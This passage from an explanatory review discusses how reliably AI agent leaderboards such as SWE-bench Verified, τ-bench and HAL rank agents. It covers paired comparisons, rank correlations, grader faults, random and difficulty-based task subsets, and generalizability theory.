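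The leading agents are hard to separate because they solve largely the same problems. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, which leaves 164 that distinguish any of them. Removing the uninformative tasks doesn't help, because a paired test already ignores tasks on which two agents agree. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 on the 209 tasks that distinguished the top 20, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbours were separable. They estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbours near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

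Their tiers differed in size, though. The 30 agents formed tiers of 8, 12 and 10 without a correction for multiple tests, and tiers of 19 and 11 with Holm's correction over all 435 pairs. Dong and colleagues, whose list was a month newer, put 23 agents in the leading tier. The number of joint leaders therefore depends heavily on the statistical rule, so a leaderboard that publishes tiers should state its rule.

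*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) tested whether the top ten would keep their order if each software project counted equally. Almost half of the benchmark's tasks come from Django. Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, 39 were too uncertain to rank, 5 were stable and 1 depended on the weighting. The study judged each pair separately, without correcting for the number of pairs, which may be why it found some stable pairs when Dong and colleagues found none.

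### Changing the leaders without ordering the neighbours

Correcting the verdicts shrank Dong and colleagues' leading tier from 23 agents to 5. This is consistent with their finding that the order of neighbouring agents is noise, because the tier depends on each agent's distance from the leader, which can be many points, while the order of neighbours depends on gaps of one or two tasks.

After the correction, all 18 agents that dropped out of the leading tier are distinguishable from the leader, but only one of the 153 pairs they form with each other is significantly different. The benchmark supports placing these 18 behind the leader but gives almost no information about which of them is best. The fifth and sixth agents can't be told apart either, and the tier boundary falls between them only because the sixth is the first agent far enough from the leader to be distinguishable from it.

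The correction makes it easier to see which agent leads, apparently because the original tests hid some real differences by passing wrong patches from weaker agents. In Yu and colleagues' scores, the gap between the first and the thirtieth agent grew from 8.4 to 12.8 points, although all the scores fell. The standard deviation rose from 2.3 to 3.2 points, while random deletion would have left it at about 2.4.

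Dong and colleagues don't report the size of the leading tier after random deletion, so its drop from 23 to 5 lacks the control they applied to the neighbours. Random deletion would also push some agents further from the leader. The uneven rejection rates and the wider spread both suggest that chance doesn't explain the whole drop, but applying the same simulation to the leading tier could settle the question with little extra work.

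Which five agents lead also depends on whether the SWE-ABS tests are right, and Dong and colleagues assume they are. They had no per-agent data on how often the tests wrongly reject patches, so they simulated these errors. When every agent had the same error rate, between 5% and 25%, no neighbouring pair became separable. They did not simulate whether the errors could change the top five.

For someone choosing an agent, a narrower version of Yu and colleagues' warning holds. The original leaderboard was a poor guide to which agents belong in the leading group, and re-grading improved it. But the new first place deserves little more trust than the old one. Live-SWE-agent leads Sonar by 1.2 points on the corrected tests, which is six tasks out of 500, and each agent's score comes from a single submission. Liu and colleagues found five cases in which a team submitted the same scaffold and model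 on different dates, and the scores within each case typically differed by 27 tasks.

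## A benchmark with four agents and faulty outcome checks

Many studies compare only a handful of agents. With so few, a rank correlation shows almost nothing about the effect of a correction, however many runs each score is based on. Junjie Chen's *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* covers 4,320 runs by four agents. Correcting faulty outcome checks lowered their overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Chen compared the agents task by task to measure how the correction affected their ranking.

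The tasks come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline while a language model plays the customer. Its name is unrelated to Kendall's τ. In one of the 115 retail tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent has to return the bottle, make no other change to the shop's database, and mention 54.04 and 41.64 in its replies.

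### How the check failed

τ-bench's grader resets the database and carries out a reference solution to determine the correct final state, but it never undoes those changes. The first verdict is still correct because the grader records the agent's result before the reset, and τ-bench's own software uses that verdict. Chen's software ran the grader again after the conversation had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the grader compared the reference solution with itself, and even an agent that said goodbye without doing anything passed the database check.

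The error therefore affects Chen's original scores but not those from τ-bench's own software. Chen sampled 30 retail tasks, though the paper doesn't describe how. Six different models played the customer, and with each one, every agent attempted each task three times in English and three times in Chinese. This gave 36 attempts per task and 1,080 runs per agent.

New runs would have differed from the old ones, since the provider offers neither a fixed random seed nor permanent model versions. So Chen replayed each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database and compared the end state with the reference. All 33,402 tool responses were identical to the originals. The fault could not affect the 137 runs that had hit the step limit, and the replay gave the original verdict for all of them. Chen left the verdicts on the agents' replies unchanged.

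The paper reports how many verdicts flipped in total, and the counts for each agent follow from its percentages:

| Agent | Pass both times | Pass, then fail | Fail, then pass | Fail both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 695 | 363 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 790 | 265 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 777 | 259 | 0 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 567 | 357 | 0 | 156 |
| All | 2,829 | 1,244 | 0 | 247 |

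The column of zeros is expected, because this fault compares the reference solution with itself, which can only add passes. On BIRD, however, verdicts flipped in both directions.

The original database check passed 4,194 runs, slightly more than the 4,183 that ended before the step limit. It probably passed all the runs that ended before the limit, whatever the agent did. The original ranking therefore depended mostly on whether agents finished and mentioned the required figures. This also helps explain why the correction affected the agents unequally. Of the runs that fail after the correction, 94% of DeepSeek's had originally passed, compared with 70% of Qwen3.8-Flash's. Qwen3.8-Flash's runs more often failed for other reasons too.

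### Every possible ρ with four agents

The original order was DeepSeek, Qwen3.7-Plus, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-Flash. After the correction, DeepSeek is third, and Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max have each moved up one place. The squared rank differences are 4, 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

Four agents have only 24 possible orders. FindStat, an online database of combinatorial statistics, lists half of Σd² for each of them, which is enough to tabulate every possible result:

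| ρ | τ | Orders giving this ρ | Two-sided p-value for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/24 = 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 3 | 8/24 = 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 1 | 10/24 = 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 4 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 22/24 = 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 24/24 = 1 |

The negative values mirror the positive ones. Even perfect agreement is not significant at the 5% level. The t approximation obscures this because its formula divides by zero when ρ = 1, and software that treats t as infinite reports p = 0.

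With four agents, ρ also changes in large steps. Swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8, while the same swap among 16 agents lowers it by only 0.003. DeepSeek originally led Qwen3.7-Plus by three runs out of 1,080. If it had failed four more, it would have ranked second in the original ordering, and ρ would have been 0.8 instead of 0.4. Fisher's confidence interval for a ρ of 0.4 runs from −0.92 to 0.99.

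The sample size of a rank correlation is the number of agents, so running each agent ten times as often would not help. The 30 tasks contain the useful information.

### The change for each agent

| Agent | Original score (%) | Corrected score (%) | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0 | 64.4 | −33.6 | −46.9 to −20.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7 | 73.1 | −24.5 | −36.3 to −12.8 |
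| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9 | 71.9 | −24.0 | −34.4 to −13.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6 | 52.5 | −33.1 | −41.5 to −24.6 |

These intervals are wide for agents with 1,080 runs each because the 36 runs on a task resemble each other. If all of DeepSeek's runs were independent, the interval around its change would be about ±2.8 points instead of ±13.3. The score fell by 19.1 points on the median task and by more than 40 on nine of the 30. Chen therefore averages the runs within each task and treats the 30 averages as the sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that the same kind of adjustment tripled the standard error on one reading test.

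### Working a paired difference

DeepSeek lost 9.07 points more than Qwen3.7-Plus. Their intervals overlap heavily, but overlap is a poor test of whether the difference is due to chance when both agents attempted the same tasks.

First, suppose they had attempted different tasks. With 30 tasks, a 95% interval extends 2.045 standard errors either way, so the standard errors of the two changes are 13.25/2.045 = 6.48 and 11.74/2.045 = 5.74 points. Independent errors would combine to

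√(6.48² + 5.74²) = 8.66

and the interval for the difference would be 9.07 ± 17.7, or −8.6 to 26.8. The data would then be compatible with no difference at all.

A paired comparison, like those on SWE-bench Verified, instead uses the 30 task-by-task differences between the two agents' changes. Chen's paired interval is 2.49 to 15.66 points, which excludes zero, with a standard error of 3.22 points. An unpaired comparison would need about seven times as many tasks to reach that precision.

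Miller gives the formula that connects the two calculations:

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks. Solving for r gives about 0.87 here. The correction took away many passes from both agents on some tasks and few from either on others. Subtracting within each task cancels this shared variation. If both agents have equal standard errors, the variance of their difference falls by the fraction r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but its own figures, 1/6 minus twice 1/24, give a half.)

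Pairing helps so much because scores usually vary more across tasks than across agents. In *UserSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 72 tasks and 11 agents, the standard deviation of the main score was 0.283 across tasks and 0.073 across agents.

Averaging repeated runs narrows the interval further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that the smallest significant difference between two typical models on a set of 164 programming problems is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Chen's 36 runs per task already provide much of the gain from averaging.

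### The leading group and the open first place

The same method applies to the agents' scores:

| Comparison | Scores | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek − Qwen3.7-Plus | Original | 0.28 | −0.82 to 1.38 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus − DeepSeek | Corrected | 8.80 | 1.98 to 15.62 |
| Qwen3.8-Max − DeepSeek | Corrected | 7.59 | 0.53 to 14.65 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus − Qwen3.8-Max | Corrected | 1.20 | −3.54 to 5.95 |

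DeepSeek's first place was uncertain even before the correction. Chen concludes that, after the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max form the leading group, ahead of DeepSeek, with no clear winner between them. This conclusion is much more informative than the rank correlation of ρ = 0.4.

But the evidence for the new group is fairly weak. The intervals imply p-values of about 0.013 for Qwen3.7-Plus over DeepSeek and 0.036 for Qwen3.8-Max over DeepSeek, without adjusting for the six pairwise comparisons among the four agents. Under Holm's method, the second result would not be significant. The first would be significant only if all three comparisons with Qwen3.8-Flash had smaller p-values, and the paper doesn't report those comparisons.

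The top two agents could well differ, but this benchmark is too small to show it. The interval for the difference between them runs from Qwen3.7-Plus being 3.5 points worse to its being almost 6 points better. With this much variation between tasks, 30 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6 to 7 points. Detecting a true lead of 1.2 points with the same probability would take about 880 tasks, more than seven times as many as τ-bench has for retail.

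The corrected scores may still contain errors. The grader accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one, so an agent that quotes 154.04 gets credit for 54.04. Chen left this rule in place. Some answer keys may also be faulty. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems in their grading or instructions. All four agents also ran through one provider, and three belong to the Qwen family, so the results are weak evidence of how the fault would affect other agents.

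### Reporting results for a few agents

With four agents, a study can publish all six paired differences, each with an interval and a p-value adjusted for the number of comparisons. *IBBench-Light* (2026), a benchmark with 12 base tasks, does this for its four models. Its significance test relies on the fact that if two models are equally good, each task's difference is as likely to favour one as the other. The smallest possible p-value therefore depends on the number of tasks rather than the number of agents. Reversing the signs of the 12 differences in every combination gives 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely outcomes, so a p-value can be as low as 0.0005. With 30 tasks, there are over a billion combinations.

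These differences are still needed when each agent's score has its own interval. Wang points out that the noise in a comparison depends on the pair, and that two agents that succeed on similar tasks are easier to compare than two that don't. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) accordingly puts each interval on the difference. It has only 15 tasks and treats its intervals as descriptions of those tasks. Miller suggests also publishing the correlation between the two agents' results, so readers can see how much pairing helped.

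Counts of wins, ties and losses show how often a lower-ranked model beats a higher-ranked one, which an average can't. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads the second-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, by 3.6 points over 100 coding tasks, with a paired interval of −1.4 to 9.7. Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher on 53 tasks, lower on 41 and the same on 6.

The choice of score also affects how many pairs of agents a small study can separate. *UserSWE* tested all 55 pairs of its agents on the same 72 tasks. Its main score separated 17 pairs, while a plain verdict on whether the agent resolved the task separated 5.

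## Random subsets of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers dozens of models, so a rank correlation is much more informative there than with four agents. This makes HAL useful for testing how many tasks one can drop before the ranking changes.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 task attempts by agents built on nine models. Three of HAL's nine benchmarks involve the web (Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA) and three involve scientific research (CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench and SciCode). The others are SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO's programming contest problems, and τ-bench's airline tasks.

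The $40,000 cost was spread very unevenly across benchmarks. The average evaluation cost $13 on ScienceAgentBench and over $450 on Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

To save money, HAL runs the 50-task SWE-bench Verified Mini and only part of AssistantBench, GAIA and SciCode. HAL's "full set" for these four benchmarks is therefore already a subset.

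### Five hundred random draws

Hardy and colleagues used a later and larger release of the HAL data, with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks. (They count the same model at two reasoning settings as two models.) To test smaller versions of the leaderboard, they followed these steps:

1. Draw k tasks at random from each benchmark, using the same tasks for every model.
2. Average each model's results within each benchmark, then average across benchmarks so that each benchmark counts equally.
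3. Compare the resulting ranking with the ranking from all the tasks.
4. Repeat this 500 times for each k.

This ranks models, with their results averaged over scaffolds, and not individual agents.

| Tasks per benchmark | Mean ρ | Lowest and highest ρ | Mean τ | Same winner (%) | Average rank change | Cost saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 0.584–0.917 | 0.634 | 64.0 | 7.2 | 94 |
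| 10 | 0.891 | 0.804–0.952 | 0.742 | 75.6 | 5.1 | 88 |
| 15 | 0.932 | 0.870–0.966 | 0.799 | 83.4 | 4.1 | 82 |
| 20 | 0.954 | 0.915–0.978 | 0.837 | 91.2 | 3.3 | 76 |
| 25 | 0.967 | 0.940–0.982 | 0.863 | 96.0 | 2.8 | 69 |
| 30 | 0.976 | 0.957–0.988 | 0.886 | 99.0 | 2.4 | 63 |

Running 15 tasks per benchmark gives a high mean ρ of 0.932 at 18% of the cost, but the mean τ of 0.799 means that about 10% of model pairs (roughly 140 of 1,431) change order. Even with 30 tasks per benchmark, τ is below 0.9, the threshold that search-engine researchers use.

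The spread matters as much as the mean because anyone using a subset to save money runs only one. With five tasks per benchmark, ρ ranged from 0.584 to 0.917 depending on the draw. With 15 tasks, the lowest ρ in 500 draws was 0.870. This variation comes only from the choice of tasks, since every draw used the same models and recorded results.

The task counts don't apply directly to other benchmarks. Fifteen tasks are 5% of USACO's 307 but 45% of AssistantBench's 33. Thirty tasks are 91% of AssistantBench and 60% of SWE-bench Verified Mini, so it is unsurprising that subsets of that size closely reproduce the full ranking.

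Gaps in the data probably raise the correlations too. Only nine of the 54 models ran on every benchmark, but the ranking must include many of the others, because nine models could not move 7.2 places on average. A model's overall average therefore depends on which benchmarks it ran on. For example, every model scored below 10% on SciCode, so running on it lowers a model's average. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, differences between benchmarks account for about 26% of the variation in task results, and lasting differences between models account for about 3%. A random subset of tasks doesn't change which benchmarks a model ran on, so even a small subset reproduces the part of the ranking that comes from these gaps. Repeating the test on only the nine models that ran on every benchmark would remove the problem, but nine is a small sample for a rank correlation.

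### The chance of ordering two agents correctly

Comparing two agents, A and B, shows why subsets with five tasks per benchmark do so much worse than subsets with 30. Let D be A's result on a task minus B's (1, 0 or −1), as in the paired comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. Let g be A's true lead, the average of D over all tasks of this kind, and d the share of tasks that exactly one of the two agents solves.

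D² is 1 on the tasks where the agents differ and 0 on the rest, so its average is d, and the variance of D is d − g². Over k random tasks, the average of D is roughly normal with mean g and variance (d − g²)/k. The subset puts A ahead when this average is positive, which has probability

p = Φ( g√k / √(d − g²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. (The formula in effect counts a tie as half right.)

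Suppose A leads by 2 points and the agents differ on 20% of tasks. Then √(0.2 − 0.0004) is 0.447. With 100 tasks, the value inside Φ is 0.02 × 10/0.447 = 0.45, and p is 67%. With 500 tasks, the value is 1.00, and p is 84%. With 50 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified Mini, p is only 62%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. For p to reach 95%, the subset would need about 1,350 tasks.

The formula also shows why agents that succeed on similar tasks are easier to compare. Their d is small, so even a narrow lead can be detected with few tasks.

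### From one pair to the whole ranking

Kendall's τ is an average over pairs of agents in which a correctly ordered pair counts as 1 and a reversed pair as −1. If a subset orders a pair correctly with probability p, that pair's expected contribution is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The expected τ between the subset's ranking and the true ranking is the average of 2p − 1 over all pairs.

*STRABLE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 108 data tables for machine learning on text and numbers, derives this result and a version for two separate sets of tasks. Two sets order a pair the same way if both orderings are correct or both are wrong. If the sets are independent and the same size, the pair contributes (2p − 1)² on average.

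The table below applies both results to five agents whose true scores are spaced 2 points apart, so the first leads the last by 8 points. Any two agents get different results on 20% of tasks.

| | Number of pairs | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, 2-point gap | 4 | 62% | 67% | 84% |
| Right order, 4-point gap | 3 | 74% | 82% | 98% |
| Right order, 6-point gap | 2 | 83% | 91% | 99.9% |
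| Right order, 8-point gap | 1 | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Expected τ with the true ranking | | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Expected τ between two separate sets | | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

With 500 tasks, nearly all the remaining errors are between agents next to each other in the ranking. Two 500-task benchmarks built the same way would still have an average τ of only 0.76, because each has its own errors. A τ of 0.76 between them would therefore not be evidence that they measure different abilities.

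The formula can also help plan a study. A pilot run gives rough values of g and d for each pair, which can be used to calculate the expected τ for any k. However, chance spreads the scores out, so observed gaps tend to be wider than the true ones, and using them uncorrected tends to overestimate τ.

### Why a subset agrees with its own full set

Hardy and colleagues' subsets don't meet the independence condition, since each subset is part of the full set it is compared with. If an agent was lucky on the subset's tasks, the same luck raises its score on the full set.

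To see how large this effect is, suppose that all agents are equally good. On each task, an agent's result then differs from the average result only by chance, with variance v. Call its average on the k tasks of the subset S and its average on all m tasks F. Across agents, the variance of S is v/k and the variance of F is v/m. Write R for the average on the m − k tasks left out, so that

F = (k/m)S + ((m − k)/m)R

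S and R come from different tasks and are unrelated, so the covariance of S and F is (k/m) × v/k = v/m. The correlation is therefore

(v/m) / √( (v/k)(v/m) ) = √(k/m)

This correlation between scores is 0.71 for half the tasks and 0.45 for a fifth. Spearman's ρ is slightly lower, at 0.69 for half the tasks. So a subset with half of a benchmark's tasks would appear to reproduce the ranking fairly well even if the ranking were pure chance.

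The solution is to compare the subset to the left-out tasks, using R instead of F. The expected correlation is then 0 if the agents are equally good.

When agents do differ, let σ² be the variance of their true scores. The same steps give

Corr(S, F) = √( (σ² + v/m) / (σ² + v/k) )

Corr(S, R) = σ² / √( (σ² + v/k)(σ² + v/(m − k)) )

In this example, a benchmark has 500 tasks, and the true scores of a group of leading agents have a standard deviation of 2 points. Any two of these agents again differ on 20% of tasks, so the variance v is half that share, or 0.1.

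| Tasks in the subset | Correlation with the full set | Correlation with the tasks left out | Correlation with the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 250 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The full-set comparison overestimates the subset's correlation with the true scores, and the left-out comparison underestimates it because the left-out tasks have sampling errors of their own. In this model, the correlation with the true scores always lies between the two, so both are worth reporting.

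HAL's nine benchmarks differ in size but count equally, so we replace the ratio k/m with its average over the benchmarks, which is 0.22 for 15 tasks per benchmark and 0.43 for 30. If all models were equally good and had run on every benchmark, their subset and full-benchmark scores would still correlate at about 0.47 and 0.66. The observed rank correlations of 0.932 and 0.976 are much higher, so overlap can't explain most of the agreement. But Hardy and colleagues don't compare the subset rankings with rankings on the tasks left out, so we don't know how much lower the correlations would be without overlap. Sampling 30 tasks per benchmark would leave only three AssistantBench tasks for such a comparison.

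*STRABLE* avoids the overlap by comparing pairs of subsets that share no data tables. Rankings from two subsets of 54 tables agreed at a τ of about 0.86. Each subset can hold at most half the benchmark, so the paper fits a curve to the results for smaller sizes and extends it. It estimates that the ranking from all 108 tables would have a τ of about 0.90 with the ranking from a second benchmark of the same size, and about 0.93 with the true ranking. The 0.93 could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on how closely matched the methods are.

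### How often the winner changes

A high average rank correlation can hide changes in first place. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the mean ρ was 0.932, but about one in six random HAL subsets ranked a different model first than the full leaderboard did.

In the example of five evenly spaced agents, the best agent beats the second-best in 67% of 100-task subsets, so it can come first in at most 67% of them, however well they order the other agents.

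*STRABLE* compares the number of tasks needed to find the winner reliably with the number needed for the whole ranking. For a given level of certainty, and if all pairs are equally noisy, the ratio is roughly

(smallest gap between any two agents / gap between the best two)²

If the leader is 4 points ahead and the closest pair elsewhere is 1 point apart, finding the winner takes about a sixteenth as many tasks as ranking every agent. On a leaderboard like SWE-bench Verified, where the top agents are about as close together as the others, finding only the winner reduces the number of tasks little or not at all.

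A lower-ranked agent can be more likely than the second-best agent to overtake the leader if its results differ from the leader's on more tasks. Suppose the second-best agent is 2 points behind the leader and their results differ on 5% of tasks. On a random subset of 100 tasks, it overtakes the leader 18% of the time. An agent that is 3 points behind but differs on 40% of tasks does so 32% of the time.

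In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten robot-control algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error. They tuned each algorithm extensively on 57 datasets, then drew 2,000 random subsets of each size and checked how often the overall winner, ACT, still came first.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner (%) |
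|---|---|
| 10 | 24.70 |
| 12 | 23.80 |
| 15 | 20.80 |
| 20 | 15.45 |
| 25 | about 10 |

Larger subsets agreed more closely with the full ranking on average, and their agreement varied less. But at sizes typical of published evaluations, between a fifth and a quarter of the subsets still had a different top agent from the full benchmark.

If anything, these percentages are low, because Omi and colleagues counted a subset only if another algorithm came first on both the average of the middle half of the scores and the average shortfall from expert performance. A subset of 20 datasets also makes up 35% of the full 57, which helps ACT keep its rank.

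They then searched the same random draws for subsets that favoured a particular algorithm. A subset of 10 datasets put Decision Transformer clearly first under both measures, and a subset of 12 did the same for another algorithm, BCQ. The original Decision Transformer paper evaluated continuous control on 12 datasets, so these subsets would not have looked suspiciously small. A random subset is fair only if the researcher draws it once, before seeing any results on it.

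### Ranking agents or ranking models

The comparisons so far use the full ranking as the standard. Hardy and colleagues also found that the reliability of that ranking depends on whether the leaderboard is meant to rank agents or the models inside them.

They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores by source. Their statistical model predicts whether an attempt succeeds from the task, the language model, the scaffold and each pairing of these. When the aim is to rank language models, the reliability is

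V_M / ( V_M + V_MT/k + V_MS/s + V_e/(ks) )

- V_M is the variance of lasting differences between models.
- V_MT is the variance that arises because some models do unusually well or badly on particular tasks.
- V_MS is the variance that arises because some models suit particular scaffolds.
- V_e is everything else, including luck in a single run.
- k is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds each model runs in.

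The formula leaves out task difficulty and general scaffold quality, which shift all models equally under the same conditions. A reliability of 1 would mean the scores reflect only lasting differences. The square root of the reliability is the correlation between observed and lasting scores, so a reliability of 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9.

When the aim is to rank agents, differences between scaffolds are part of what the benchmark should measure. V_MS then moves from the errors to the lasting differences, together with the variance between scaffolds. This changes the results dramatically:

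| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for agents | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
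| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

The number of tasks has little to do with how well a benchmark ranks models. CORE-Bench Hard, with 45 tasks, ranks them best, and Online Mind2Web, with 300, ranks them worst. As the number of tasks k grows, V_MT/k and V_e/(ks) approach zero but V_MS/s stays the same, so reliability can't exceed V_M/(V_M + V_MS/s). Adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability most on τ-bench Airline, by 0.097.

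Online Mind2Web illustrates the scaffold term. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better there with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. The order of the models therefore depends on the scaffold, and testing on more websites won't remove that dependence.

The published figures fit a design with one scaffold per model (s = 1). Under that design, a limit of 0.153 implies that V_MS is about 5.5 times V_M. Running each model in three scaffolds would divide the V_MS term by three and raise the reliability from 0.148 to about a third.

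The exact values for models are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. The estimate was 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947). The contrast between these two benchmarks is much better supported than any single value. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so its estimate depends largely on the analysis's assumptions.

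Despite its high reliabilities for agents, HAL may still be unable to separate agents with similar scores. Reliability, like τ at TREC, rises when weak entries join strong ones, and HAL includes both. With 50 tasks and the same task noise as before, reliability would be 400/(400 + 20) = 0.95 if the agents' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, but only 4/(4 + 20) = 0.17 if the standard deviation were 2 points. Hardy and colleagues accordingly describe their results as specific to the current set of competitors.

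To find out which model is best across many kinds of work, spreading tasks over more benchmarks is a better use of money than adding tasks to one. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number is spread over nine, because a model that happens to suit one benchmark then gains much less from it overall. They estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71, while the full set costs more than $47,000. In the random draws, 15 tasks per benchmark gave a mean ρ of 0.932, but the reliability is more useful because it estimates agreement with lasting differences between models rather than with HAL's own ranking.

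### Errors that the subset and the full set share

Hardy and colleagues state that a subset's agreement with the full ranking shows how much of the ranking's information the subset keeps, not whether the ranking is valid. Random sampling can't reveal a fault that affects the whole benchmark, because the fault appears about as often in the subset as in the full set.

After paying for the HAL runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one of the τ-bench scaffolds gave the model worked examples taken from the benchmark. They excluded that scaffold from their analysis, but Hardy and colleagues list it among the three in their airline data. Any model that gained from those examples would also gain in nearly every random subset, so ρ between the subset and full rankings would stay high.

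Kapoor and colleagues found other problems when they used language models to search the agents' logs. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents came across the benchmark's answers online. On AssistantBench, CORE-Bench and SciCode, agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those failures may be due more to the test setup than to the agent, and a smaller random sample would contain them in the same proportion.

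Outside benchmarks give some idea of how reliable the full ranking is. Hardy and colleagues compared a simple average of HAL scores with four of them, leaving out any HAL tasks that overlapped with the outside benchmark. They made the same comparison with their own estimate of each model's lasting ability, which adjusts for tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks.

| Outside benchmark | Models | τ with HAL's simple average | τ with the adjusted estimate |
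|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The adjusted estimate did better in all four comparisons, but with so few models, every interval for the improvement included zero. The simple average's agreement with the outside benchmarks averaged only 0.46, and a subset that reproduced the simple average's ranking perfectly (ρ = 1) would agree with them no better.

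## Subsets chosen from past results on Terminal-Bench and other agent benchmarks

Random subsets of HAL ranked models much like the full leaderboard on average, but Hardy and colleagues found that a single small random subset could do far worse. Once a benchmark has been running for a while, its record of which agents solved which tasks can guide the choice of subset. Ndzomga tested one of the simplest ways to use this record, running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved. On average, these subsets ranked agents better than random ones did, but most of the gain came from three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which had by far the most agents, they did no better than random subsets.

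### Why tasks of middling difficulty

A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't affect the ranking. If 50 of 100 agents solve a task, the task separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs of agents. A task that 30 agents solve separates 2,100 pairs, and a task that 10 solve separates 900. The number of separated pairs is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve the task.

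Item response theory, a method from educational testing, leads to the same expression. In its simplest form, the probability that an agent solves a task depends on the agent's ability θ and the task's difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Fisher information measures how precisely one result pins down θ. It is the squared slope of this curve divided by the variance of the result. The slope is p(1 − p), and so is the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, which gives

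I(θ) = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

The information peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. It is still 0.21 at 30% or 70% and falls to half its peak at about 15% and 85%. Ndzomga chose the narrower band of 30% to 70% in advance, aiming to remove about half the tasks. In a later check on seven benchmarks, this seemed a reasonable compromise. A band of 10% to 90% gave an average ρ of about 0.98 but removed only about 30% of the tasks, while 30% to 70% gave 0.95 and removed 60%.

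The share of tasks the rule removed ranged from 44% on τ-bench Airline to 70% on USACO. Across Terminal-Bench and six HAL benchmarks, the rule cut the total from 1,006 tasks to 373. For an agent of median cost, running only the selected tasks on the six HAL benchmarks would save about $447, assuming all tasks within a benchmark cost the same.

Ndzomga ranks agents by their average result on the selected tasks. Predicting their scores on the full set requires a ridge regression, which gives each task its own weight and penalizes large weights.

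### Holding agents out

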